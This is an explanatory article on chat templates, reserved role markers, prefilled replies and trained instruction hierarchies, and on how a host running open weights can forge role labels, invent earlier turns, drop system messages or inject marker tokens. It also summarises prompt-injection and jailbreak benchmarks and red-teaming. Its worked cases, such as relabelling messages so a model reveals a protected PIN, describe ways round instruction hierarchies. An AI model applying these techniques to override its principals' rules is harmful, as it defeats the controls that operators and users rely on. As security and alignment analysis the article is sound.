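# Chat templates, role markers and prefilled replies when the host controls the model's input

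## What does a chat model read, and who writes it?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages, as ChatGPT does. The model receives a conversation as a single row of numbers, although the screen shows an exchange between two parties. Everything the model reads is in that row, including the standing instructions, the person's questions, the model's earlier answers and any web page the application has fetched. Special markers in the row show where each message begins and ends, and whose it is.

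The host is the party that runs the model and so decides what it receives. It composes the row and its markers, and can therefore attribute text to any speaker, including the model. With a commercial service, the host is a company. But several companies also publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers a computer needs to run them, and with open weights the host may be an application or a person at home.

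### One sequence

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, that has a number in the model's vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number, the token id. Given the ids x₁ to xₙ, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The host's software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds its id to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that signals a stop.

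All chat models, like other language models, just continue a sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, calls this the critical insight for understanding them. A first stage of training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. A second stage, fine-tuning, uses conversations written in a fixed format, and after it the model continues a question with an answer. The instructions and the user's messages reach the model in the same sequence of tokens.

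The markers are also tokens, usually reserved ones, which are vocabulary entries that the model developer (the organisation that trained the model and released its weights) has set aside for structure and that ordinary text should never produce. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and a small number of these are reserved for the chat format. Each token id, reserved or not, selects a learned vector of 2,880 numbers, and the network computes on those vectors, so it takes in a marker the same way it takes in a comma. A marker affects the model as it does because it always appeared in the same sort of place during training, and no part of the network checks who put it there.

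### From a list of messages to token ids

An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which labels whose message it is. The common roles are user, assistant (the model) and system, which holds instructions for how the model should behave. Many formats can now also mark tool results, such as the results of a web search or the output of code that the model asked to run.

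The chat template is a small program that turns this list into a single sequence. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, which the company has since replaced with newer documentation, includes a template for its first chat models that is thirteen lines long when formatted for reading. This template writes a beginning-of-sequence token, then goes through the messages, wrapping each user message in an opening and a closing marker and adding an end-of-sequence token after each assistant message. If user and assistant messages do not alternate, or if a message has any other role, it stops with an error.

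That last rule left no place for a system message, so Mistral's own software pasted the system text above the first user message, inside the same markers, with a blank line between the two. For the next version of the format, it pasted the text above the last user message instead. A message that an application labels "system" may therefore reach the model as the beginning of a user message.

Most templates end with a cue that opens the assistant's turn. In training, the model's replies always came right after these tokens. Hugging Face warns that without the cue, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Mistral's format needs no separate cue because the marker that closes the user's message serves as one.

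OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format it calls Harmony. According to OpenAI's guide to the format, every complete message consists of a start marker, a header that names the role, a message marker, the content and an end marker, in that order. There are five roles. The system message holds settings such as the model's identity, the date, the amount of reasoning and the built-in tools. The developer message holds the application builder's instructions and any functions the model may call. This naming is confusing because Harmony's developer role is what other formats call system, as XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, from the documentation of a fine-tuning toolkit, points out. The user and assistant roles are as before. For the fifth role, tool, the header gives the name of the particular tool. OpenAI also trains the models to prioritize the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant,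 tool when instructions conflict.

Assistant messages also carry a label called the channel. The analysis channel is for the model's reasoning before its final answer, the commentary channel is mostly for function calls, and the final channel is for what the user should see. OpenAI advises against showing users the analysis channel because it did not train the model's reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answers.

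The guide's example is a list of one message, with the role "user" and the content "What is 2 + 2?". As text, this becomes a start marker, the word "user", a message marker, the question and an end marker, followed by the cue, which is another start marker and the word "assistant". In token ids, the start marker is 200006, the message marker is 200008 and the end marker is 200007. The question begins with 4827, 382, 220, 17, 659, 220, 17, which stand for "What", "is" with its leading space, a space, "2", "+" with its leading space, a space, and "2". The cue is 200006 and 173781.

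Only the markers in this sequence are reserved. According to the source code of OpenAI's renderer, *openai_harmony/encoding.rs* on docs.rs, the words "user" and "assistant" go through the tokenizer as ordinary text. They name a role only when they come directly after a start marker.

The sequence breaks off in the middle of a header, and the model takes over from there. OpenAI prints the ids of a whole reply:

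| What the model writes | Token ids |
|---|---|
| channel marker, "analysis", message marker | 200005, 35644, 200008 |
| User asks: | 1844, 31064, 25 |
| "What is 2 + 2?" | 392, 4827, 382, 220, 17, 659, 220, 17, 16842 |
| Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. | 12295, 81645, 13, 51441, 6052, 13 |
| end marker, start marker, "assistant" | 200007, 200006, 173781 |
| channel marker, "final", message marker | 200005, 17196, 200008 |
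| 2 + 2 = 4. | 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13 |
| return marker | 200002 |

That is thirty-six tokens, seven of them markers. Here the model writes role markers itself when it ends its reasoning message and opens a second message under its own name. The host's software is supposed to stop the loop when the return marker appears.

When the user asks something else, the host sends the whole conversation again, with edits. OpenAI tells hosts to replace the return marker with an ordinary end marker and to drop the reasoning, so a follow-up about 9 / 2 comes after a history in which the assistant just answered "2 + 2 = 4." The exception is reasoning that led to a tool call, which stays in until the model has finished with the tools. The model keeps no record of its earlier turns, so it has only the host's version of them.

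Google's Gemma 4, another open-weight model family, would get the same arithmetic question in a different format. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* gives the sequence as a begin-turn marker, the word "user", a line break, the question and an end-turn marker. A begin-turn marker and the word "model", Gemma's name for the assistant, then cue the reply, which is "2 + 2 = 4." followed by an end-turn marker. If the system turn contains a certain control token (Google's term for a reserved token), the model first writes its reasoning between markers that open and close a thought channel.

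The formats also differ in structure. Harmony puts reasoning in a separate message, while Gemma 4 nests it inside the model's turn. Harmony also has a role for tool results, whereas in Gemma 4 the application puts them inside the model's turn, between tool-response markers. Gemma 4 has a system role, but earlier Gemma models had only user and model roles, as Google's older formatting page explains.

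### A marker as one id or as several pieces

A marker appears in print as a short word between brackets or similar signs, and anyone can type those characters. When someone types them, what the model receives depends on how the software encodes them.

Mistral has used both ordinary text and reserved tokens to mark user messages. In its first format, the opening marker was an abbreviation of "instruction" in square brackets. The tokenizer handled it like any other text, perhaps as three tokens for the opening bracket, the letters and the closing bracket. A user who typed the same characters into a message could produce the same tokens, and Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* acknowledges that nothing prevented this. From the second version on, the opening and closing markers are reserved tokens with the ids 3 and 4, and the bracketed abbreviation is only a way for people to write the opening marker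 down. If a user types it, the tokenizer should still produce the ordinary text tokens, which no longer mark the start of a user message.

Mistral AI also says that users will never inject the new markers, because the markers exist only as ids. This is true of Mistral's own procedure, which encodes each message separately and inserts the ids around it, but not of reserved tokens in general. Whether a marker's characters become the one id or several pieces depends on the program that converts the text to ids.

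OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, lets the calling program decide how to handle text that matches a reserved token, but its main encoding function raises an error by default. According to a comment in GeneNetwork's copy of the code, such tokens can trick a model into doing something its operators do not want. A fuller version of the comment, in a port on docs.rs, describes how the caller can lift the restriction for individual tokens. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, turns the error off and has tiktoken encode marker characters as ordinary text. The Harmony renderer encodes markers with a dedicated function that fails unless the result is exactly one id. It uses a separate function to encode the content of every message as ordinary text, including system and developer messages.

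Much other software works differently. Mistral AI says its own approach converts the request directly to ids, while the Transformers library's approach is closer to converting the request to a string and then the string to ids. In the second approach, the template's markers and any marker characters inside a message are in the same string before the tokenizer runs. The tokenizer receives only characters, so if it turns the template's markers into reserved ids, it will do the same to a user's, unless something has filtered or escaped them beforehand.

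The host ultimately makes the choice by picking the software and its settings. Users never make it, though they may well benefit when a host chooses carelessly.

### Writing the start of the reply

The cue is the last thing in the sequence before the model starts generating, so the host can add more text after it. A prefill is text placed at the start of the assistant's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it.

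The standard use of prefilling is to get an answer in a format a program can read, such as JSON, a notation for structured data in which an object begins with an opening brace. A model asked for JSON may first write a sentence introducing it, and the program then can't parse the reply. If the host writes the brace itself, the natural continuation is the rest of the object. Hugging Face's example also supplies a field called "name" and the opening quotation mark of its value, so that the model next writes a name. The company recommends the technique for getting more accurate instruction following when one knows how the reply should begin.

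A template normally closes each assistant message with an end marker. To prefill a reply, the software only has to leave out the marker after the last message. Hugging Face's library has a setting for this, which cannot be combined with the setting that adds the cue for a new message, because that cue would begin a new turn instead of continuing the last one. The library's text-generation pipeline does not need the setting, because it treats the last message as a prefill whenever that message has the assistant role.

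With reasoning models, it matters where the prefill goes. Text in the answer field closes the reasoning block before the model has produced anything, so the model cannot use the block to reason before answering. If the text goes in the reasoning field instead, the block stays open and the model continues reasoning that someone else began. Google suggests a kind of prefill as a routine fix for the larger Gemma 4 models, which sometimes start reasoning even with thinking mode off. Adding an empty thought to the prompt makes their behavior more stable.

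In all these cases, nothing in the finished sequence marks where the host's text ends and the model's begins. A brace supplied by the host has the same token id as one the model would have chosen, and the model computes its next token from either in the same way.

### The parties and what each can write

Five parties can influence the sequence. The model developer trains the model and sets the format. The host runs the model. The application builder makes a product on top, such as a shop's help desk, and the user types into that product. The fifth party writes third-party content, meaning the web pages, emails and files that the application feeds in, and may not know that a model will read it. One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both model developer and host for the models behind its API, an interface through which other companies' programs send requests.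 A hobbyist running gpt-oss on a home computer is host, application builder and user.

| Party | Through a hosted API | On self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and sets the format; often the host as well | Publishes the weights and the format; writes nothing once the model is running |
| Host | Every token: markers, settings, cue | Every token, but the host is now whoever has the weights |
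| Application builder | A list of labelled messages, including instructions and the account of earlier turns | Every token if it runs the model itself, otherwise whatever its host accepts |
| User | The content of user messages, as far as the application passes it on | The same, or every token if the user is also the host |
| Third-party content | Text inside a message or tool result, where the application puts it | The same |

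The application builder's row lists more than one might expect. OpenAI's API reference describes the input as a list of messages that make up the conversation so far, and the customer supplies that list. A conversation typically opens with a system message and then alternates between user and assistant messages, but OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* says customers don't have to follow this pattern. Nothing in the list proves that the model wrote the assistant messages.

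The customer does not control the step that turns the message list into token ids. OpenAI's Harmony guide says that people who use gpt-oss through a provider can ignore the format, because the provider handles it. The evidence on whether a customer can insert a reserved token through OpenAI's own API is weaker, because it comes from a user and not from OpenAI. An answer in the company's forum thread *What are the custom special tokens in tiktoken/token libraries?* says the API does not encode reserved tokens for customers, apart from an end-of-text token on the older completions interface. This is consistent with how the Harmony renderer treats content.

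A host can also change a message's role label before the model reads it. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, an earlier version of *harmony utils* took each message's role directly from the request. The newer code removes a leading system or developer message, extracts its instructions and can put them in Harmony's developer message. Customers who send the same request to two hosts may therefore have their instructions placed at different ranks, and they couldn't tell from the reply.

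A host running its own copy of the weights can skip even this step. The function that runs a model in Hugging Face's library takes token ids, which need not come from a template. OpenAI's renderer will not turn message text into a marker, but it produces a plain list of numbers, which the host can edit or replace with one written by hand. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that some deployers will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its API. It also says that once the weights are released, it cannot add further mitigations or revoke anyone's access.

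## How is an order of roles trained into a model?

A role marker only identifies whose message the model is reading. Models learn from examples whose instructions to follow when two messages conflict. Researchers call the learned rule an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions in a higher-ranked role override conflicting ones in a lower-ranked role.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an order of roles. They argued that many attacks worked because models gave text from a user or a web page the same priority as the application builder's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first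 attempt to fix the problem by training.

The comparison is limited because a computer's processor blocks actions a program isn't allowed to take, while training on a hierarchy only makes a model more likely to respect the ranking. It is therefore useful to ask how much more likely the training makes it.

### Examples of conflict

The 2024 ranking put system messages first, user messages second, the model's own outputs third and tool outputs last. The system message came from the application builder. OpenAI later added a developer message for builders, ranked just below the system message.

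The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, if a system message sets up a car sales bot, the bot should answer in Spanish when the user asks, because the request fits the job, but it should not become a gardening helper if told to. Wallace and colleagues also counted unrelated requests, such as asking the car bot to explain an equation from fluid dynamics, as conflicts. They wanted the model to ignore a conflicting instruction where possible and to refuse if it could not otherwise continue.

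To make training examples with compatible instructions, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", and split them up. They placed the parts in different roles and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, even a harmless one, which is simple but would be too strict for many real tasks.

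They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained the same way but without them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. The model also did better on attacks that weren't in its training data, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Stating the ranking in a system message, without the training, helped much less.

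After training, the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues took results like this as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy. The jailbreak result is hard to interpret that way because, according to the paper's appendix, the jailbreak text was in the system message, the highest rank, so resisting it did not require putting a higher role above a lower one. The model may have become more likely to reject text that looks like an attack. It also did worse on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, which fits that explanation.

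Some of the ordering probably arises without training aimed at it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training data now consist largely of conversations with role labels, in which the replies almost always obey the system message. A model trained on enough of these conversations may learn to favor system messages even if none of them contains a conflict between roles.

### The rule, worked through with a PIN

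Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, wrote the hierarchy as a formula. They rank the roles system, developer, user, tool. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable replies, C₁ for the system message, C₂ for the developer message and so on. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Then, going down the ranking:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

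Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role can narrow the set of replies that the roles above it allow. If a role's instructions would rule out every reply in that set, the model ignores those instructions.

Take a system message that tells the model not to reveal the PIN 1234, and a user who asks for the PIN.

1. The system message accepts only replies that keep the PIN secret, so B₁ contains those replies.
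2. There is no developer message, so nothing changes and B₂ equals B₁.
3. The user accepts only replies that give the PIN. No reply can both give it and keep it secret, so the intersection is empty, the request drops out, and B₃ still equals B₁.

The model should therefore refuse. But the formula only excludes replies that reveal the PIN, so an irrelevant remark about the weather would also satisfy it. The model has to learn what makes a good reply from the rest of its training.

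If the user had asked for an answer in French instead, the intersection would not have been empty, and the model would have had to answer in French without giving the PIN. If the user asks for both the PIN and French in one message, the formula, read literally, treats the two requests as one set and drops both. A sensible model would refuse in French, so the formula is best read as a simplification. It also doesn't cover two conflicting instructions in the same role, but a prompt in the paper's appendix adds that the later one replaces the earlier one.

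OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a short account of the same work, gives an example in which refusing would be a poor answer. A developer message tells a math tutor not to give away answers, and the user asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The preferred reply withholds the solution but still helps by starting to factor the equation and asking the user what comes next.

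### The training loop

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to teaching a model an order of roles. The model is given conversations with conflicting instructions and rewarded for following the instruction from the higher-ranked role. OpenAI found several problems with this method. If the model fails because the instructions are difficult, it learns nothing about ranking them. If another model grades the replies, it sometimes grades them wrongly. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, such as the classic one of refusing everything that looks suspicious.

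Guo and colleagues designed their training data around these problems. They began with task skeletons, each containing one or more higher-ranked instructions, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instructions are easy to follow on their own, such as including a certain word, producing valid JSON, avoiding emoji or keeping a PIN secret. Harder tasks combine two to six of them. A language model wrote the skeletons, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the skeletons whose graders sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand.

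The Python grader depends only on the higher-ranked instruction, so it stays valid whatever text goes into the slot. This lets a second model fill the slot with attacks during training. The attacker, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message and tests it on the current version of the model in training. It is told whether the reply passed, then revises the message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts. Its last message goes into the skeleton. The model in training then writes several replies to the finished conversation, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

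Some training tasks only look forbidden, to discourage blanket refusal. For example, a system message might give a password and say that it is not confidential, and a model fails the task if it refuses to reveal the password. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, a loss that measuring robustness alone would have missed.

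### What the training changed

The researchers applied this to GPT-5 Mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI. Robustness here means the share of conversations in which the reply follows the higher-ranked instruction despite the conflict.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human red-teaming | 63.8% | 88.2% |
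| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Chat replies preferred over those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The human red-teaming is the most demanding test in the table. Guo and colleagues had 127 remote workers attack the models and let them refine their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, instead of 33, but succeeded much less often. Adding a second model that checked each reply for violations lowered their success rate further, to 7.1%. But the tasks were of the same kinds as in training, so the result is better evidence of resistance to new attacks than of good behavior in new situations.

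The perfect score on the internal injection test should be interpreted more cautiously, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the improved model. The attacker's success rate began low and climbed throughout training. An opponent with enough computing power and unlimited attempts can apparently still find attacks that work. A host running open weights is in that position, since nobody else can limit its attempts.

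Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between the system message and the developer message. The score for these conflicts stayed at 86%, while the neighboring scores rose by 11 or 12 points. The system message carries the rules of the model's provider, and the developer message carries those of a customer building on the model. The trained model also did somewhat worse in ordinary chat. OpenAI released only the training data, not the model, so outsiders can repeat the method on other models but cannot test this one.

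### The ranking in gpt-oss

OpenAI had already trained a hierarchy of roles into its open-weight gpt-oss models, which are more relevant here because anyone can run them. Companies that serve gpt-oss may let customers add a developer message to every prompt, which customers could use to get around the model's guardrails. To prevent this, OpenAI collected Harmony-format conversations in which instructions from different roles conflict, and trained the models on them to follow the hierarchy.

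The model card gives these pass rates, with OpenAI's closed o4-mini for comparison:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tries to extract the system message | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| User tries to trigger a phrase the system message restricts | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| System message forbids a phrase | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| System message protects a password | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
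| Developer message forbids a phrase | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Developer message protects a password | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The open models generally did worse than o4-mini, and OpenAI says it does not yet know why. But they resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that a system message may give less protection against jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini, and adds that application builders can fine-tune the open models to make them more robust.

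In all six tests, the attack comes from the user. None includes a conflict between a developer message and a system message, although OpenAI gave that conflict as its reason for the training. Because of this gap and the flat result for GPT-5 Mini, the top of the ranking has the least evidence.

### Tests by outsiders

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security firm HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of models in *IH-BENCHMARK*, though not gpt-oss. They ran 32 model configurations, 13 of them open-weight, through 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some, a user asks for something the system message rules out, such as a forbidden word. In others, the user asks for an ordinary task, such as a summary of recent emails, and the tool result contains another instruction.

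| Model | System against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average, 13 open-weight configurations | 78.6% | 55.5% |
| Average, 19 closed configurations | 88.7% | 79.3% |

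When there was no conflict, the 32 configurations passed more than 96% of comparable tasks on average, so most failures come from the conflict rather than an inability to do the work. The average gap between open and closed models is much smaller than the range among open models. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B scores above the closed average in both columns, while Qwen 3 follows the instruction in the tool result almost every time.

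The two Gemma rows come from the same weights. Turning reasoning off lowers the score on tool results by 15 points, and by 26 for a smaller Gemma 4 model. Part of the trained hierarchy seems to depend on the model reasoning through conflicting instructions before it answers, and the host decides whether reasoning is on.

A model's score also depends on the kind of instruction in the tool result. On average, the 32 configurations kept to the user's wishes in 80.3% of cases where the tool text was meant to make them disclose information, but in only 49.8% where it was meant to change the language or format of the reply. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless requests to measure the hierarchy separately from general safety training. They concede that the two may overlap, particularly when the model acts as an agent. A model might reject an action because it is suspicious, whatever role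 the request came from.

Models did worse on earlier benchmarks. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two from 2025. IHEval ranked four sources (system, user, conversation history and tool outputs) and found that performance dropped sharply when they conflicted. Control Illusion found that models respond more to social signs of authority than to role labels. Zeng and colleagues ran the Control Illusion tests on older open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, which followed the system message in only 4.3% to 17.8% of conflicts. When both instructions were in the user message and the wording gave one of them more standing, for instance by attributing it to a CEO and the other to an intern, the models followed the favored one in 31% to 61% of cases.

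The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the gap between 18% and 78.6% does not measure progress. They also seem to disagree about whether changing the prompt's wording helps. According to Zeng and colleagues, IHEval found little benefit from stating the hierarchy in the prompt. In IH-Benchmark, strengthening the system message raised average compliance with it from 78.3% to 93.2% when users contradicted it, though the benefit varied a lot between models. The results probably differ because the stronger wording in IH-Benchmark was attached to a particular rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it, which is more specific than a general statement of rank.

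A host can also change how much influence the system message has relative to the user's text without rewording the prompt or training the model. As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for every token and uses them when it writes. Zeng and colleagues locate the parts of the network where the user's text influences the first word of the reply more than the system message does. They then scale up the stored vectors for the system message and scale down the user's. On the Control Illusion conflicts, this raised compliance with the system message to as much as 92%. The method also works in reverse, and they used it to make models favor the intern over the CEO. Only someone who runs the model can edit these vectors.

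### Who wrote the label?

All of this training assumes that whoever wrote a message was entitled to the role on its label. Wallace and colleagues state the assumption in passing when they say that system messages "can only be provided by the application developer". None of their training examples teach the model to check this, and it is hard to see how they could, since the model receives only the sequence.

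The assumption is reasonable in a hosted API because of access control. The service identifies which account sent a request and can limit the roles that account may write in. These checks run on the company's servers before the model receives any tokens, so they aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

Newer training methods still rely on software outside the model to assign each piece of text its role. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes a five-level hierarchy in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The required margin between the two replies is larger when the conflicting roles are further apart in the hierarchy. The method also uses special delimiter tokens, as well as learned vectors that mark which role each piece of text belongs to.

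If a label is false, the training helps whoever wrote the label. Suppose the host in the PIN example swaps the two messages, putting the request for the PIN in the system message and the order to keep it secret in the user message. B₁ now contains only replies that give the PIN. Applying the order to keep it secret would leave no replies, so the model ignores that order. A model that always follows the hierarchy will reveal the PIN every time, while a poorly trained one might sometimes keep it secret. This is why *When Context Gets Root* calls correct labelling a security requirement, and why outsiders try to forge role markers.

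OpenAI describes the role hierarchy in gpt-oss as a way for the companies that serve the model and the developers who build with it to control guardrails, each at their own level. Someone who runs gpt-oss at home controls both levels, so they can write whatever they want in the system message.

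## What can a host write that an API customer cannot?

API customers label messages too, but the service then turns their list of messages into tokens and can reject, relabel or add messages on the way. A host with its own copy of the weights does this step itself, and nobody checks the result. For each thing a host can write, it helps to ask what the rest of the model's reply will assume and whether a customer could get the same effect through an API.

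### The system slot

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, puts OpenAI's fixed rules above every role in its ranking. Only OpenAI may supply system-level instructions. Customers may send developer, user and assistant messages in any order. OpenAI may add a system message, and the customer may not know about it.

OpenAI's *Chat* reference still lists system messages among the types a customer can send, but labeling a message "system" no longer gives it the top rank. Since o1, OpenAI has told customers to use developer messages instead. According to a reply written from OpenAI's perspective in the company's forum thread *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, the API converts system messages to developer messages for o1 and does the reverse for the older GPT-4o.

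A host running gpt-oss can write the system message, which ranks above the developer message. OpenAI recommends reserving the system message for settings and a fixed sentence identifying the model, and putting instructions in the developer message. But this is advice for getting good performance, and a host can ignore it.

In vLLM 0.11.1, the environment variable VLLM_GPT_OSS_HARMONY_SYSTEM_INSTRUCTIONS determines where the instructions go. If it is on, vLLM adds them to the identity line of the system message; otherwise, it puts them in the developer message. When a customer uses OpenAI's newer Responses interface, the code also changes the label "system" to "developer", with a comment that the user is trying to set a system message. The code for ordinary chat messages leaves the label unchanged.

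The system slot marks an instruction as coming from the party with the most authority in the conversation. The slot also holds facts, such as the date. vLLM fills in the server's date unless the host supplies another, and the model has no clock to check it against. If the host writes 2031, the model has little evidence that the year is different.

The host can also leave out the system message. gpt-oss then gets no date or list of built-in tools, and it reasons at its default medium level. Nothing in the input indicates that a message is missing, since OpenAI's simplest example of the format has no system message either. Any restrictions a company had put in that message are gone, leaving only what the model learned in training. An API customer can leave out its own instructions but can't remove a message that OpenAI inserts.

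vLLM does something similar in normal use. When a client continues an earlier conversation through the Responses interface, the code drops the system and developer messages of previous requests and keeps only the newest instructions, in order to match OpenAI's behavior. The model then reads its own earlier answers without the instructions that shaped them.

### The PIN example with other labels

In the PIN example, a system message forbids the model to reveal the PIN 1234, and the user asks for it. Harmony writes role names as ordinary words after a start marker, so a host can swap the words "system" and "user". The swap changes neither the instructions nor the rule the model learned for ranking them. This table applies that rule to several labellings, always with the instruction to keep the PIN secret first.

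| Label on "keep the PIN secret" | Label on "tell me the PIN" | Replies the rule allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| system | user | those that keep it secret | The model refuses |
| developer | user | those that keep it secret | The model refuses |
| user | system | those that give it | The model reveals the PIN |
| user | developer | those that give it | The model reveals the PIN |
| user | user | those that give it | The model reveals the PIN |
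| tool | user | those that give it | The model reveals the PIN |

In the last four rows, the model reveals the PIN by following its training. In the third row, the full swap, the request outranks the secrecy order and cancels it. When both are user messages, they have equal rank, and the later instruction replaces the earlier one. In the last row, the secrecy order looks like program output, which ranks below everything a user says.

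A real model may not behave as the table shows. The third row puts a system message after a user message, but OpenAI's examples for gpt-oss always put the system message first, so the model may handle the third row's order less reliably. A host could avoid this by also reordering the messages.

Customers of OpenAI's API can't produce the third row because they can't write system messages, but they can get the same result with a developer message, as in the fourth row. An application builder's instructions may outrank its users' instructions but not OpenAI's, whereas a host can demote any instruction, whoever wrote it.

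The host already knows the PIN, since it put the PIN in the sequence. Relabelling matters more when the instruction restricts what the model will do, because the host may then get something it didn't already have.

It also has harmless uses. Anthropic lets customers write system messages for its Claude models, even in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* suggests using one when a user types something while Claude is busy with tools. The application deliberately gives the user's words a higher rank by passing them on in a system message that introduces them as the user's, and Claude can take them into account without dropping its current task.

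Anthropic treats a system message as coming from the application builder and gives it precedence over the user's messages, so it ranks like OpenAI's developer message, despite its name. But Anthropic also trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, including those in system messages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because their training against prompt injection can make them treat it as untrusted text. For these two models, Anthropic advises customers to put the user's words in a user message instead.

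In at least some current models, an instruction's rank depends on the message's position and apparent purpose as well as its label. The table is incomplete because it ranks instructions by label alone.

### Turns that never happened

OpenAI's Model Spec defines an assistant message as one sampled from the language model, but also lets customers send assistant messages the model did not generate.

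A host can add an earlier turn in which the model promises to answer only in rhyme, and the model will continue the conversation as if it had made that promise. Under the Model Spec, assistant messages carry no authority, so the promise isn't an instruction, but a model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier turns may well keep it. An invented user message can do more, because user messages do carry authority. The host can use one to grant a permission that no user gave, or to claim that the user has a profession that makes a question look routine.

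Customers can also supply the earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main interface, tells them to do so. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. OpenAI adds that a model behind its API has no way to detect whether there is a user distinct from the application builder.

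API customers can therefore invent conversation history as hosts can, at least for ordinary messages. Anthropic has begun to restrict this for the model's reasoning. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks, which the customer sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains that the API rejects a request if the customer has edited, reordered or rebuilt the thinking blocks in the latest assistant message.

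With newer Claude models, the API also returns an error if the customer has changed the system message, the tools or any message before a thinking block since Claude produced that block. According to *Preserved thinking*, an article in Anthropic's help center, this applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

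Anthropic's main reason is to prevent distillation, the collection of a model's output to train another model without permission. A customer could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to print the reasoning inside. The feature's developer documentation, a separate page also titled *Preserved thinking*, gives another reason, which is to stop anyone from taking reasoning that Claude produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under a different, possibly hostile set.

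The check does not prove that the history is genuine. A customer can remove the thinking blocks, or ask the API to drop those that fail, and the API will then accept the altered conversation. Anthropic recommends a version of this for long conversations, in which the application replaces all earlier turns with its own summary. But the customer cannot rewrite the history and keep the original reasoning.

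A self-hosted gpt-oss has no such protection. vLLM's code for the Responses interface takes a reasoning item from the request as plain text and adds it to the conversation under the assistant role. It doesn't check for a signature, and even if it did, a host could write its own token sequence. The model can then start from reasoning it did not produce. An Anthropic customer can imitate this only by putting the text in an ordinary message.

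### Stopping after the user marker

A chat service ends the prompt with the cue for the assistant's turn, so that the model replies. A host can end it earlier, right after the marker that opens a user message, and the most likely continuation is then something a user might write.

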